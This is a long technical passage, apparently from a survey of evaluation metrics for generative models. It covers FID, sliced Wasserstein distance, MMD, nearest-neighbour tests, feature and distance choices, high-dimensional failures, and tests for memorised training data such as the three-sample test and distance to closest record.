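Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, exploited this weakness with actual images. Chen started with 512 images of random noise and adjusted their pixels until the mean and covariance of their Inception features nearly matched those of a reference set of ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for other real photographs. Kernel Inception Distance (KID), an MMD with a cubic polynomial kernel on the same features, had the same problem, at 0.000009 for the photographs and −0.00005 for the noise.

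The comparison overstates the problem because Chen fitted the noise images to the same reference set used to score them. The noise images therefore reproduced that set's chance peculiarities, which new photographs can't do. In a fairer test, Chen compared real CIFAR-10 features with an artificial two-cluster distribution that had the same mean and covariance. With 2,000 points in each set, the artificial features had an FID of 24.5 and the real ones 24.3. With 25,000 points, the values were 2.00 and 1.99. The artificial features no longer scored better than real ones, but FID still couldn't distinguish the two.

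These numbers also show how much FID depends on the size of the sets. A perfect model would have scored about 24 with 2,000 images and about 2 with 25,000, so FIDs are comparable only when they come from equally large sets. Bischoff and colleagues found that FID needed more than 2,000 images to clearly distinguish a diffusion model's output from ImageNet. FID also gave a larger distance between two sets of non-dog photographs than between dogs and non-dogs, possibly because the sampling error is larger for more varied images. The sliced Wasserstein distance, MMD and classifier accuracy, computed on the same features, all correctly put dogs and non-dogs further apart than the two non-dog sets.

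### Sliced Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance between two sets of points is the smallest average distance the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. It is easy to compute on a line, because the best plan matches the points of the two sets in order, from lowest to highest. In the eight-point example, each generated point is 9 above its matching real point, so the distance is 9. Unlike the same-sample proportion, the distance grows if the generated points move farther away, reaching 99 if they move another 90 units.

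In many dimensions, an exact calculation takes time proportional to $n^3$. The sliced version instead projects both sets onto $L$ random directions and averages the one-dimensional distances:

$$\mathrm{SW} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|x^{\ell}_{(i)} - y^{\ell}_{(i)}\right|$$

Here $x^{\ell}_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest real value along direction $\ell$, and $y^{\ell}_{(i)}$ is the corresponding generated value.

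Slicing also reduces the amount of data needed. Tran and Schreuder (2025), in *Minimax-Optimal Two-Sample Test with Sliced Wasserstein*, note that the error shrinks as $n^{-1/d}$ in $d$ dimensions for the ordinary distance and as $n^{-1/2}$ for the sliced distance. In 20 dimensions, halving the error therefore takes about a million times as many points without slicing and four times as many with it. They turned the sliced distance into a permutation test that projects and sorts the points once, then changes only the labels. For data within a bounded region, they proved that the smallest sliced distance the test can reliably detect shrinks at the best possible rate.

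That guarantee is less reassuring when the sliced distance is tiny, because the statistic can miss a difference confined to a few directions. Most random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular to any given one. If the mean of one coordinate out of 1,000 is off by one standard deviation, the shift along a random direction averages only 0.025 standard deviations. With 10,000 points in each set, chance typically produces a difference of about 0.014 standard deviations between the two sets' means.

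Bischoff and colleagues ran this test with 10,000 points per set and between 5 and 1,000 dimensions. Only the trained classifier consistently detected the shifted coordinate. Adding unchanged coordinates does not alter the best possible accuracy, which is 0.69. The sliced distance did much better when the difference was in every dimension. MMD performed poorly partly because they used the same bandwidth for every number of dimensions.

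### The smallest change each test detects

Grossi, Letizia and Torre (2024), in *Refereeing the Referees*, measured sensitivity directly for applications in particle physics. They distorted a known distribution by controlled amounts and searched for the smallest distortion at which the average statistic crossed the 95% threshold. The table shows their results for correlated Gaussian data in 20 dimensions, with 50,000 points in each set. Smaller numbers mean a more sensitive test. The likelihood ratio requires the exact densities of both distributions, so they could calculate it only for some distortions.

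| Distortion | Sliced Wasserstein | Fréchet distance | MMD | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum shift of a column's mean, in standard deviations | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.060 | 0.006 |
| Maximum increase in a column's spread | 2.1% | 1.7% | 2.3% | 0.15% |
| Share of each column shuffled separately | 2.8% | 0.5% | 3.1% | not available |
| Standard deviation of added noise | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.74 | not available |
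| Seconds to compute the threshold | 313 | 3,821 | 13,843 | not given |

In the first two rows, the differences between the three sample-based statistics are within the uncertainty. The Fréchet distance was clearly best at detecting shuffled columns, which weaken correlations but leave each column's own distribution unchanged. The data here is Gaussian, which favours the Fréchet distance because a Gaussian is fully described by its mean and covariance. But it was also the most sensitive to shuffling on mixtures of Gaussians and on simulated particle jets. MMD was the slowest. Grossi and colleagues used a fourth-degree polynomial kernel for it because that kernel needs no tuning, but a well-chosen Gaussian kernel might have done better. They didn't test a trained classifier.

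The likelihood ratio detected shifts about nine times smaller than any of the others could. On a 20-dimensional mixture of Gaussians, the gap grew to a factor of about 200. Grossi and colleagues drew the standard deviations at random between 0 and 1, so some clusters in that mixture were probably very narrow in some dimensions, and even a small shift of a narrow cluster changes the likelihood a lot. So when both densities are known exactly, a test that uses them can detect much smaller shifts than one that uses only samples.

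For most distortions of the mixtures, the best sample-based statistic was a much simpler one. It finds the largest gap between the real and generated cumulative distributions in each column, then averages these gaps over the columns. It detected a shift about one ninth the size of the smallest that MMD could detect. It can't detect wrong correlations between columns, so it would have to be used with a statistic that can, such as the Fréchet distance.

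Units matter for these statistics too. Each particle jet had three columns, one of them a momentum whose values can be far larger than the others. In the original units, the Fréchet distance detected shuffling only when it affected at least 22% of each column. After Grossi and colleagues rescaled every column to the same spread, that threshold fell to 0.6%. It also fell from 80% to 8% for MMD and from 31% to 5% for sliced Wasserstein. The column-by-column statistic gave essentially the same results in either scale.

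### When the statistics disagree

A classifier's advantage in high dimensions depends on having plenty of data. Chen compared several tests on CIFAR-10 with only 200 images in each set, after reducing the images' Inception features to 128 dimensions. The table gives the percentage of 300 trials in which each test detected a fault at the 5% level. MIND is a sliced Wasserstein statistic, and ZID is Chen's own proposal.

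| Fault | FID | KID | MIND | Trained classifier | ZID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread 5% too small | 8 | 6 | 18 | 3 | 97 |
| Noise added to the features | 7 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 68 |
| Shift in the main direction | 67 | 97 | 93 | 11 | 91 |
| Two of the ten classes missing | 93 | 88 | 83 | 15 | 85 |

The classifier was a small network trained on only half of the 400 images, and its detection rate was only slightly above the 5% false-alarm rate. FID, KID and MIND were good at detecting a shift or missing classes but almost useless for detecting a small change in spread.

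For MMD, and so for KID, the reason is a cancellation like the one in the same-sample proportion. If the generated points are packed too tightly, similarities within the generated set are higher than the pooled average and those within the real set are lower. MMD adds the two, so the changes largely cancel. ZID also uses the difference between the two similarities, and combines the sum and difference for three measures of similarity. The sign of the difference shows whether the generated set varies too little or too much.

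Chen designed ZID to detect this kind of fault, so its lead in the first two rows isn't surprising. The density score, an older score built from balls around real points, does as well there. It detected those two faults in 96% and 86% of trials, but the missing classes in only 6%.

The statistics agree more often on images from trained generators. Chen varied the guidance strength in DiT, a diffusion model, and FID, KID and ZID all rated the same setting closest to real photographs when averaged over six classes. For StyleGAN2, a GAN that generates faces, Chen restricted the samples to more typical faces by varying degrees, and all three statistics ranked the degrees in the same order. But for BigGAN, an older GAN, FID was best with a mild restriction on the samples, while KID and ZID were best with none.

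Bischoff and colleagues compared two generators of chest X-rays, a GAN and a version of Stable Diffusion. The sliced Wasserstein distance, the classifier, MMD and a Fréchet distance on features from a medical network all put the GAN closer to real X-rays. The GAN's images seemed very close to real ones on the other three statistics, but the classifier could still easily tell them apart. For a one-dimensional model of how long monkeys take to make a decision, the classifier scored about 0.5, as if the model were perfect, while MMD and the sliced Wasserstein distance still showed a difference from the real times. Bischoff and colleagues therefore recommend using several complementary statistics and comparing each result with the value for two sets of real data.

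## What nearest-neighbour comparisons owe to the choice of distance

A change of units shifts every model's log-likelihood by the same amount, so it can't change which model scores best. But the same points can have different nearest neighbours under a different distance, so a model with a good nearest-neighbour score under one distance can have a bad one under another.

### Distances between pixels

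The usual distance between two images is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values. This distance can be very large for images that look alike. In a picture of vertical stripes, alternately black (0) and white (255) and each two pixels wide, moving the stripes sideways by two pixels changes every pixel value by 255. A plain grey picture differs from the original by only 127.5 at each pixel, so it is half as far from the original as the shifted picture is.

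Theis and colleagues showed that shifting a photograph slightly can change its nearest neighbour. They cropped the top-left 28 by 28 pixels from each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, then moved the crop window one pixel down and one pixel to the right, four times. For each shifted crop, they found the nearest neighbour among the original crops. The shifted images looked almost the same, but in their examples a two-pixel shift was enough to make a different photograph the nearest neighbour. They add that this becomes more likely as the dataset grows, because there are more photographs that could be closer than the correct one.

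Pixel distances also distort the comparison of whole sets. When Xu and colleagues computed their scores on pixels, every score changed as if slightly shifted or rotated photographs came from a different distribution. The 1-NN accuracy for real images fell as they mixed in more GAN images, when it should have risen. It fell again when they replaced clusters of real images with the cluster centres, probably because an average image, like the grey picture, is fairly close to everything.

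### Which features to use

The standard remedy is to measure distances between features from a pretrained network, such as the ResNet-34 that Xu and colleagues used. Two other networks trained to classify photographs gave similar results. Even a ResNet-34 with random weights worked for most scores, although 1-NN accuracy then rose only slightly as the images got worse.

Features are biased too, however, because a network keeps what was useful for its training task. Inception learned to sort photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023), Stein, Cresswell and colleagues mapped which parts of an image most affected the Fréchet distance. With Inception features and pictures of faces, these parts were typically outside the face, whereas with DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, they usually covered the structure of the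 whole image.

Stein and colleagues compared the scores with human judgement. They generated 100,000 images from each of 41 models across four datasets and asked over 1,000 paid participants whether individual images were real or fake. A model's human error rate is the share of images that participants got wrong. Diffusion models had the highest error rates on three datasets and were level with GANs on the fourth, a set of faces, yet GANs often had the better FID. Outside CIFAR-10, no common score computed on Inception features correlated strongly with human error. Computing the Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features instead largely removed the disagreement.

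The change of features helped nearest-neighbour scores less. Precision, the share of generated images that fall within balls around real images, did not consistently follow human error even with features that worked well for the Fréchet distance. Human error also measures only fidelity. Strong guidance made one diffusion model's images more convincing but less varied, and its DINOv2 distance correctly got worse. The correlations are also based on only 8 to 13 models per dataset. With eight, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level, so a moderate one could easily go undetected.

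DINOv2 has since become a common choice, and *CADMA* uses it for that reason. But DINOv2 comes in several versions, which give different distances. *GPIC* (2026) found that the Fréchet distance changes with the size of the network and with whether it has registers, extra inputs that reduce artefacts in its features. In three of the four sizes, the versions with registers gave consistently lower distances.

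Changing the features can also change the rankings. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) compared image editors using the Mahalanobis distance, which rescales the features by their covariance. With features from CLIP, a network trained on pairs of images and captions, OpenAI's editor scored 46.5 and Qwen's 53.7, where lower is better. With features from DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, Qwen's editor did better, scoring 85.4 to OpenAI's 96.8. The paper calls the rankings consistent, but they agree only below the top two editors.

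Inception features gave the highest accuracy for automatic comparisons of diversity in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025), and changing the features did not reverse any conclusion. However, *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (2026) finds that agreement with people depends strongly on which network is used.

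A newer problem is that generators are increasingly trained with the same networks used to evaluate them. *AdvFD* (2026) describes methods that use the Fréchet distance itself as a training objective. *Generate in Reconstruction Space, Match in Semantic Space* (2026) tested a generator trained to match features derived from Inception. The generator did worse than comparable generators on every score but one under CLIP and DINOv2, which were not used in training, so its FID was misleading.

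The overlap can be less direct. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) reports that its sampling method had the best DINOv2 distance in all nine tests. In one of them, however, the generator's original sampler had a better MMD on CLIP features, 0.559 against 0.602. That generator works in a space built on DINOv2 features, so CLIP features give the more independent comparison. Most of this evidence concerns Fréchet distances and MMD, but a nearest-neighbour score computed on the same features would have the same bias.

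### Scaling the columns of a table

Tabular data has no standard feature network, so the evaluator has to decide how much each column counts. Suppose one real patient is 170 cm tall and weighs 70 kg, another is 171 cm and 75 kg, and a generated patient is 190 cm and 71 kg. The table shows how far the other two are from the first patient.

| Unit of height | Distance to the real patient | Distance to the generated patient | Nearest neighbour |
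|---|---|---|---|
| Metres | 5.00 | 1.02 | Generated |
| Centimetres | 5.10 | 20.02 | Real |

When height is measured in metres, it barely affects the distance, and the first patient's nearest neighbour is the generated one, but when height is measured in centimetres, the nearest neighbour is the real one. The 1-NN accuracy for these patients therefore depends on a choice of unit that has nothing to do with the model.

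Dividing each column by its standard deviation removes the dependence on units. If heights have a standard deviation of 10 cm and weights one of 15 kg, the distances are 0.35 and 2.00 in any units, and the nearest neighbour is a real sample. This treats a typical difference in height as equal to a typical difference in weight, which is reasonable but still a choice. A column that appears twice, once in centimetres and once in inches, still counts twice. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this kind of overlap, but it must be modified to handle exact duplicates because they leave the covariance matrix without an inverse.

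Outliers can distort the scaling. Suppose one row in 1,000 has a generated income of a billion euros, and the evaluator computes the standard deviation from all the rows together. The standard deviation is then about 32 million euros, so a difference of 30,000 euros between two ordinary people shrinks to 0.001. Income has almost no effect on which rows are neighbours, and the comparison misses the other errors in that column. Computing the scale from real rows that aren't part of the comparison, and using it for every model, is safer. Another option is to replace each value by its rank, so that increasing transformations such as taking logarithms don't change the neighbours.

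Categories need a different rule, since subtracting "Spain" from "France" means nothing. The statistician John Gower proposed a widely used one in 1971. For two rows $x$ and $y$ with $C$ columns, Gower's distance is

$$d(x,y) = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C} d_j, \qquad d_j = \begin{cases} |x_j-y_j|/R_j & \text{for a number} \\ 0 \text{ or } 1 & \text{for a category} \end{cases}$$

Here $R_j$ is the range of column $j$, and a category contributes 0 if the two entries match and 1 if they don't. Every column contributes between 0 and 1, but the columns aren't equally influential. If ages run from 18 to 98, a smoker and a non-smoker of the same age are as far apart as two smokers whose ages differ by 80 years. Nearest neighbours will therefore usually agree on smoking, but their ages may differ widely. Dividing by the range also makes a numerical column very sensitive to outliers.

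The common alternative is to give every category its own column of zeros and ones and use the Euclidean distance. If the evaluator also standardises these columns, rare categories get far more weight than common ones. A category that applies to 1% of rows has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so a row that has it and a row that doesn't are about 10 units apart in that column.

Neither distance handles zero-inflated columns well. If a model generates tiny amounts where the real data have exact zeros, the difference is too small to affect which rows are neighbours once other columns vary. Adding a yes-or-no column for "exactly zero" makes the difference detectable. A classifier built from decision trees avoids much of this problem, because rescaling a column doesn't change the ways a threshold can split it.

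Nearest-neighbour scores are currently used for tabular data. Tugnoli, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Improving TabPFN's Synthetic Data Generation by Integrating Causal Structure*, report nearest-neighbour adversarial accuracy for datasets that have 4 to 38 columns and sometimes mix numbers with categories. Their main score compares correlations between columns, using a separate formula for each pairing of column types. A nearest-neighbour score has to combine all column types in a single distance, so a published score is hard to interpret without knowing the distance and the scaling.

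### When every nearest neighbour is in the same set

A sensible distance can still fail in many dimensions. Take two sets of Gaussian points with the same centre in 1,000 dimensions. In the tight set, every coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, and in the wide set it is 1.2. If two independent points have standard deviations $a$ and $b$, the difference between them has variance $a^2+b^2$ in each coordinate, so their typical distance in $d$ dimensions is

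$$\sqrt{d\,(a^2+b^2)}$$

| Pair of points | Typical distance |
|---|---|
| Both in the tight set | $\sqrt{2000} \approx 44.7$ |
| One in each set | $\sqrt{2440} \approx 49.4$ |
| Both in the wide set | $\sqrt{2880} \approx 53.7$ |

Individual distances vary by only about one unit around these values. With 1,000 points in each set, a wide point is typically about 46.5 from the nearest tight point and 50.3 from the nearest wide one. Almost every point in either set therefore has its nearest neighbour in the tight set.

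Every point's nearest neighbour is a tight point, so the tight points all match their own set and the wide points never do. The same-sample proportion is therefore 0.5, almost exactly the 0.49975 expected if the distributions were equal. Using five or ten neighbours gives the same proportion, because those are all tight points too.

Yet the two sets are easy to tell apart by distance from the centre, which is about 31.6 for tight points and about 37.9 for wide points, with hardly any overlap. The fault also shows in the log-likelihood. If the real data are the tight set and the model generates the wide one, the model's average log-likelihood is about 29.5 nats below the best possible.

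Reporting the two accuracies separately reveals the problem, because they are 100% and 0% instead of about 50% each. The model's samples vary too little if they are the tight set and too much if they are the wide one.

With unlimited data the proportion would approach 1, since the densities barely overlap, but no real dataset is large enough. Chen and Friedman (2013) explain in *A new graph-based two-sample test for multivariate and object data* that a sphere in many dimensions has room for a huge number of points that are all closer to its centre than to each other. They estimate that number at about $10^{10}$ in 30 dimensions and $10^{20}$ in 65. Until the outer set has about that many points, their nearest neighbours will still be further in.

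They demonstrated the failure with 1,000 points per set in 100 dimensions, using a test related to the nearest-neighbour one. It joins all the points into a tree with the shortest possible total length and counts the links between the two sets. When only the means differed, the test usually detected it. When they also made one set's standard deviation 10% larger, the test usually missed the difference, even though the distributions now differed more. In a typical run, 979 links joined the two sets, close to the 1,000 expected if the distributions were identical. But 991 links joined two points from the narrower set and only 29 joined two from the wider set, when identical distributions would give about 500 of each.

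### Remedies for the failure in high dimensions

One remedy is to change the distance, for instance by treating points as close if they are equally far from the centre. Chen and Friedman rejected this because it only suits one kind of difference. They kept the distance and changed the statistic. Count the links within each set, and let the vector $u$ hold the differences between these two counts and their averages under random relabelling. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the counts under relabelling, the new statistic is

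$$S = u^\top \Sigma^{-1} u$$

The statistic grows when either count is far above or below its expected value, so a surplus in one set can't cancel a shortage in the other. In simulations with 50 points per set, it was only slightly worse than the older test at detecting a difference in means.

Chen (2026), in *Cursive*, reviews the tests that followed, which apply the same idea to ranks, kernels and other measures of similarity. One simulation compares two sets of 100 points in $d$ dimensions, whose spreads differ by a factor of $1+1/\sqrt{d}$. In 30,000 dimensions the spreads differ by less than 0.6%, and the Chen–Friedman test still detected the difference nearly every time. MMD and the energy test lost substantial power as $d$ increased.

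Making the ordinary test two-sided doesn't help if it uses the overall same-sample proportion, because that proportion is at its expected value. Kanekar's two-sided test works because it counts links from the first set to the second. In the 1,000-dimensional example, that count is zero if the first set is the tight one and as high as possible if the first set is the wide one.

In many dimensions, a few points, called hubs, also become neighbours of many others, so the score depends heavily on which set the hubs belong to. *Mitigating dimensionality effects with robust graph constructions for testing* (2023) proposes choosing links between points by a rule that favours short distances but penalises points with too many links. According to Chen's review, this improves the test's power most when the two sets differ in spread.

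### Why the sets should be equally large

When the two sets differ greatly in size, the same-sample proportion varies little between models. With 100 real and 9,900 generated points, it ranges only from an expected 0.980 for a perfect model to 1 for a useless one. Computing the accuracy separately for real and generated points and averaging the two gives a perfect model an expected value of about one half, whatever the set sizes.

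The average still depends on the ratio of generated to real points when the model has faults. If a model is perfect except that half its samples are static, the large-sample formula gives an average accuracy of 0.667 for sets of equal size. With nine generated points for every real one, real points have more generated neighbours and the average falls to 0.545, which looks like an improvement even though the model is unchanged.

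*Graph-Based Two-Sample Tests for Data with Repeated Observations* (2017) describes a case in which adding observations to one set lowered the power of the link-counting test. Hubs help to explain why. If 100 real and 900 generated points are labelled at random, a point labelled "real" matches a given neighbour about 10% of the time, and a point labelled "generated" about 90%. Relabelling a hub therefore changes the total number of matches a lot, which adds noise. When the sets are the same size, the two chances are equal and this source of noise disappears.

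*A weighted edge-count two-sample test for multivariate and object data* (2016) introduced a correction for sets of unequal size that gives less weight to links within the larger set. If the weights are $1/(n-1)$ for links between real points and $1/(m-1)$ for links between generated ones, a hub contributes the same amount on average whether it is labelled real or generated. For grading a model, it is usually simpler to generate as many points as there are real ones, which is common practice and is what *CADMA* does.

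Even when the two sets are the same size, the total number of points matters, as in the example of the rounded incomes. The comparison misses faults much finer than the gaps between points, and in many dimensions those gaps shrink slowly as points are added. In $d$ dimensions, halving the typical distance to the nearest neighbour takes $2^d$ times as many points, which is 64 times as many for the six columns of POWER and nearly nine trillion times for the 43 columns of MINIBOONE. Strong relationships between columns can reduce this number a lot, but finding out by how much requires studying the table.

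Detecting coarse differences takes far less data. With ResNet-34 features, Xu and colleagues found that 1-NN accuracy could separate GAN images from real ones with relatively few samples, while the Wasserstein distance needed at least 1,000. Splitting the data into groups quickly removes this advantage. Stein and colleagues had about 100 generated images for each ImageNet class, which they considered too few for reliable nearest-neighbour estimates within a class.

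## Copied training data

Memorisation means generating copies or near-copies of training examples. Because these closely match real data, a model that memorises its training set can appear perfect when judged by a two-sample statistic. Memorisation defeats the purpose of a model meant to produce new examples, and it is worse if the training set contains medical records, which the copies could reveal.

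Held-out log-likelihood detects a model that only reproduces its training data. But if the model generates properly 1% of the time and copies otherwise, its log-likelihood is at most 4.61 nats lower than if it always generated properly, as with the noise mixture. Sample-based statistics can detect copying better or worse than log-likelihood does, depending mostly on which real data the evaluator uses.

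### 1-NN accuracy below one half

If the generated set is identical to the real set it is compared with, every point's nearest neighbour is its own copy in the other set, at distance zero, so the 1-NN accuracy is 0 instead of the ideal one half. An accuracy well below one half is therefore a sign of copying, and a one-sided test that rejects only high accuracies will miss it.

A copying model usually draws training examples at random, so it repeats some and skips others. If it makes as many draws as there are training examples, it skips about 37% of them. The accuracy against the training set is then about 0.30 if ties are broken at random.

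The same copying can go undetected when the samples are compared with a separate test set. Training and test examples come from the same distribution, so copies of training examples mix with test examples just as new examples would. With 2,000 draws from 200,000 training photographs, only about 1% of the copies have a duplicate among the draws, and the accuracy stays very close to one half. The accuracy rises with more repetition, to about 0.69 when the draws, training set and test set are all the same size, but an ordinary flawed model could also produce that value.

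Xu and colleagues computed each score against the training set and against a validation set, then took the difference. They simulated memorisation by mixing training images into a set of other real images. This difference grew with the share of training images for 1-NN accuracy, MMD, FID and the Wasserstein distance, but not for the Inception score, which uses no real images. They also tested two GANs and found overfitting only when there were very few training examples.

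Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020) point out in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models* that the gap can disappear if the evaluator uses only part of the training set. With 50,000 training images and 10,000 generated ones, the evaluator can use only 10,000 training images if the two sets are to be equal in size. Only one copy in five then has its original in the comparison, and the accuracy for a pure copier rises to about 0.45.

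### Good GAN scores from a few memorised images

A model may not even need to memorise the whole training set to score well. In *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models*, Thanh-Tung and Tran (2020) looked for the smallest set of training images that would get a perfect or nearly perfect score. One image per class is enough for the Inception score. An early version of precision and recall groups images into clusters, and one image from each cluster is enough.

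A model can get high precision and recall, as measured with nearest-neighbour balls, by generating only the two training images that are furthest apart. With $k = 1$, the ball around each image reaches the other, so the balls are large enough to cover the training set. This works only if the model generates each image once, because repeated copies shrink the balls to radius zero and bring recall close to 0.

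Thanh-Tung and Tran also tested neural net divergence, which trains a network to separate real from generated images and had been proposed as a way to detect memorisation. A lower score is better. A generator that added fresh noise to 1,000 memorised MNIST digits scored much better than one that replayed all 60,000 training digits without noise. This is probably because the network never saw the same noisy image twice, so the digits seemed more varied than they were. When Thanh-Tung and Tran generated a fixed set of 60,000 noisy images before training the network, adding noise made the score worse, as it should.

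### The three-sample test

Meehan and colleagues measure the distance from each held-out real point and each generated point to its nearest training point. If the model has learned the distribution without copying, the two groups should be about equally far from the training set. Generated points that are systematically closer than the held-out points suggest copying.

A model can copy in one region and generate poor samples in another, so the test works region by region:

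1. Divide the space into regions by running k-means on the training set.
2. In each region, compare every generated point with every held-out point, and count the pairs in which the generated point is further from the training set. Call this count $U$.
3. Convert the count into a score with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for a model that matches the data. With $m$ generated and $n$ held-out points in the region, this is

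$$Z = \frac{U - mn/2}{\sqrt{mn(m+n+1)/12}}$$

4. Average $Z$ over the regions, weighting each by its share of the held-out points and leaving out regions with too few generated points. The result is called $C_T$.

The third step is the Mann–Whitney test, a standard way to compare two groups by rank. For example, suppose a region has 40 generated and 40 held-out points, which form 1,600 pairs. If the generated point is further away in only 400 of them, $Z$ is −3.85, which is strong evidence that the generated points are too close. A positive $Z$ means they are too far away. The normal approximation needs more than 20 points of each kind.

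Like a p-value, $C_T$ becomes more extreme as the sets grow. If generated points are further away in 45% of pairs, $Z$ is −1.2 with 100 points of each kind and −12.2 with 10,000. The share of pairs, $U/mn$, is a better measure of the degree of copying.

### Experiments with the three-sample test

Meehan and colleagues began with two-dimensional data in the shape of two interlocking crescents. They modelled it with a Parzen window estimate, which copies the training points when its kernels are narrow and blurs them when the kernels are wide. They used 2,000 training points, 1,000 held-out points and 1,000 generated points, and varied the kernel width from 0.001 to 10. The likelihood was highest at a width of about 0.13.

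The Fréchet distance, a score based on counts in bins, and the cluster version of precision and recall barely changed between that width and the narrowest. 1-NN accuracy fell slightly. A three-sample test based on MMD also failed to detect the copying. $C_T$ was close to 0 at the best width and moved sharply away from 0 at narrower and wider widths.

They repeated the experiment on MNIST, after compressing each digit to 64 numbers. $C_T$ again separated copying from blurring, although it indicated slight copying at the width with the best likelihood. The 1-NN accuracy was misleading because the models that copied most had accuracies closest to one half. This happened because most of the training digits they had copied were missing from the comparison.

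The next experiment tested 20 VAEs of increasing size. The larger ones had negative values of $C_T$, and the lower bound on held-out log-likelihood was best for models with $C_T$ near 0. The gap between the training and held-out bounds showed no clear pattern, so for these models the held-out bound was more useful than the gap. One VAE had a $Z$ of −8.54 in one region of digits and +3.30 in another, and these would have partly cancelled in a single test on all the digits.

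The last experiment tested BigGAN on the ImageNet classes for coffee, soap bubbles and schooners. Each class had 1,300 training images, 2,000 generated images and 50 held-out images. $C_T$ was well below zero at most settings, while the 1-NN accuracy for training images stayed around one half. But 50 held-out images are too few to put 20 in each of three regions. The $Z$ values for the individual regions that the paper presents as copied, −1.46 for coffee and −1.00 for soap bubbles, are also within the range of chance.

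Dividing the space into regions doesn't help when copies and poor samples occur in the same region. *Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2023) tested this case with crescent-shaped data, where some generated points were copies and others were too far from the training set. The three-sample test missed the copying in several settings, even when scored on the region with the strongest sign of copying. A newer method that examines each training example separately detected it every time.

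### Low variety can look like copying

Generated points can also be close to the training set without being copies. In the earlier example of tight and wide Gaussian sets in 1,000 dimensions, suppose the wide set is the real data, with 1,000 training points, and a model generates the tight set. The model copies nothing, but its points are typically about 46 from the nearest training point, compared with about 50 for held-out points, so the three-sample test would indicate extreme copying.

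Meehan and colleagues varied how far BigGAN's random inputs could be from typical values, and $C_T$ rose towards zero only when they allowed nearly the full range. Restricting the inputs makes images less varied, which could lower $C_T$ by itself, so the BigGAN result is harder to interpret.

Comparing each generated point's distance to the training set with its distance to the held-out set directly distinguishes copies from points that are too typical. A copy is close only to the training set, while a point that is too typical is close to both. The main test for copying in tabular data uses this comparison.

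### Distance to closest record

The distance to closest record (DCR) of a synthetic row is its distance to the nearest row in the training table:

$$\mathrm{DCR}(s) = \min_{x \in \text{training}} \|s - x\|$$

For tables with both numerical and categorical columns, the distance is usually the Euclidean distance over the numerical columns plus the number of categorical columns that differ. Researchers often report the mean over all synthetic rows and treat a higher value as more private. A model that generates nonsense rows far from any real row therefore scores very well. The distance can also be low without any copying. *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024) points out that if real rows are naturally close together, synthetic rows will be close to them too, whether or not any particular person was in the training table.

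A comparison with held-out rows corrects for that natural closeness. In *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) describe a common pass-or-fail version, in which the synthetic table passes if the 5th percentile of its rows' distances to the training table is at least as high as the 5th percentile for held-out rows.

The other version finds the share of synthetic rows that are nearer to a training row than to any held-out row. *TabKDE* (Alishahi, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) treats 50% as ideal and converts the share into odds, so 58% becomes 1.38 and 95% becomes 19. Its generator picks a training row and moves it by a distance typical of the gaps between real rows. It had average odds of 1.41, against 1.02 for TabDiff, a diffusion model, and 22.15 for SMOTE, an older method that places new rows between neighbouring real ones. A generator tuned to these gaps could pass the percentile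 test by design, even though every synthetic row starts from a real one.

### An 80/20 split

The ideal share is 50% only if the training and held-out tables are the same size. If 8,000 rows are used for training and 2,000 are held out, the real row nearest to a new synthetic row will be a training row 80% of the time even if the model copies nothing, because 80% of the real rows are training rows. Comparing that share with 50% would wrongly suggest serious leakage.

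Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Creation begins with understanding*, correct for this by subtracting the expected share and setting negative results to zero. With $n$ training and $h$ held-out rows, the adjusted score is

$$\max\left(\text{share} - \frac{n}{n+h},\; 0\right)$$

The adjusted score still depends on the split. If 10% of the synthetic rows are exact copies and the rest are new, an 80/20 split gives a share of 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%, so the adjusted score is 2 percentage points. With equal tables, the same model would have a share of 55% and an adjusted score of 5 points. Dividing the adjusted score by its largest possible value removes this dependence. The result is 2/20 for the 80/20 split and 5/50 for equal tables, both 10%.

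Li and colleagues compared ten generators on 12 tables. The results below include CTGAN, a GAN for tables, and TabDDPM, another diffusion model.

| Table | Training rows | Expected share | SMOTE | CTGAN | TabDDPM | TabDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 32,561 | 67% | 94.4% | 67.5% | 68.0% | 70.6% |
| Default | 27,000 | 90% | 98.6% | 90.1% | 90.4% | 91.6% |
| Heart | 189 | 70% | 99.6% | 75.6% | 98.7% | 86.5% |
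| Liver | 241 | 70% | 97.5% | 71.1% | 100% | 72.1% |

TabDDPM was close to the expected share on the two large tables but almost always nearer to the training rows on the two small ones. SMOTE was far above the expected share on all four. SMOTE's adjusted score is 83% of the largest possible excess on Adult and 86% on Default, but in points it is about 28 and 9, which makes Adult look three times worse. Averaging adjusted scores over tables, as Li and colleagues do in one comparison, therefore gives less weight to tables with small held-out sets.

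Li and colleagues count a synthetic row only if it is strictly nearer to the training table, so ties lower the share. A tie occurs, for example, when a common combination of categories appears in both tables, because a synthetic row with that combination is at distance zero from both.

### Nearest-neighbour adversarial accuracy

Tugnoli and colleagues take their nearest-neighbour adversarial accuracy from Yale and colleagues (2020). It is the average of the 1-NN accuracies for real and for synthetic rows. A score of one half is ideal, and a score near 0 means that nearly all the synthetic rows are copies.

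As with images, a score of 0.5 against held-out rows is no evidence against copying, so the evaluator also needs the score against the training rows. But copies and poor samples can offset each other in that score. If half the rows in each table have a copy in the other and the remaining rows are completely separate, the score against the training table is 0.5.

### Copies of a few rows

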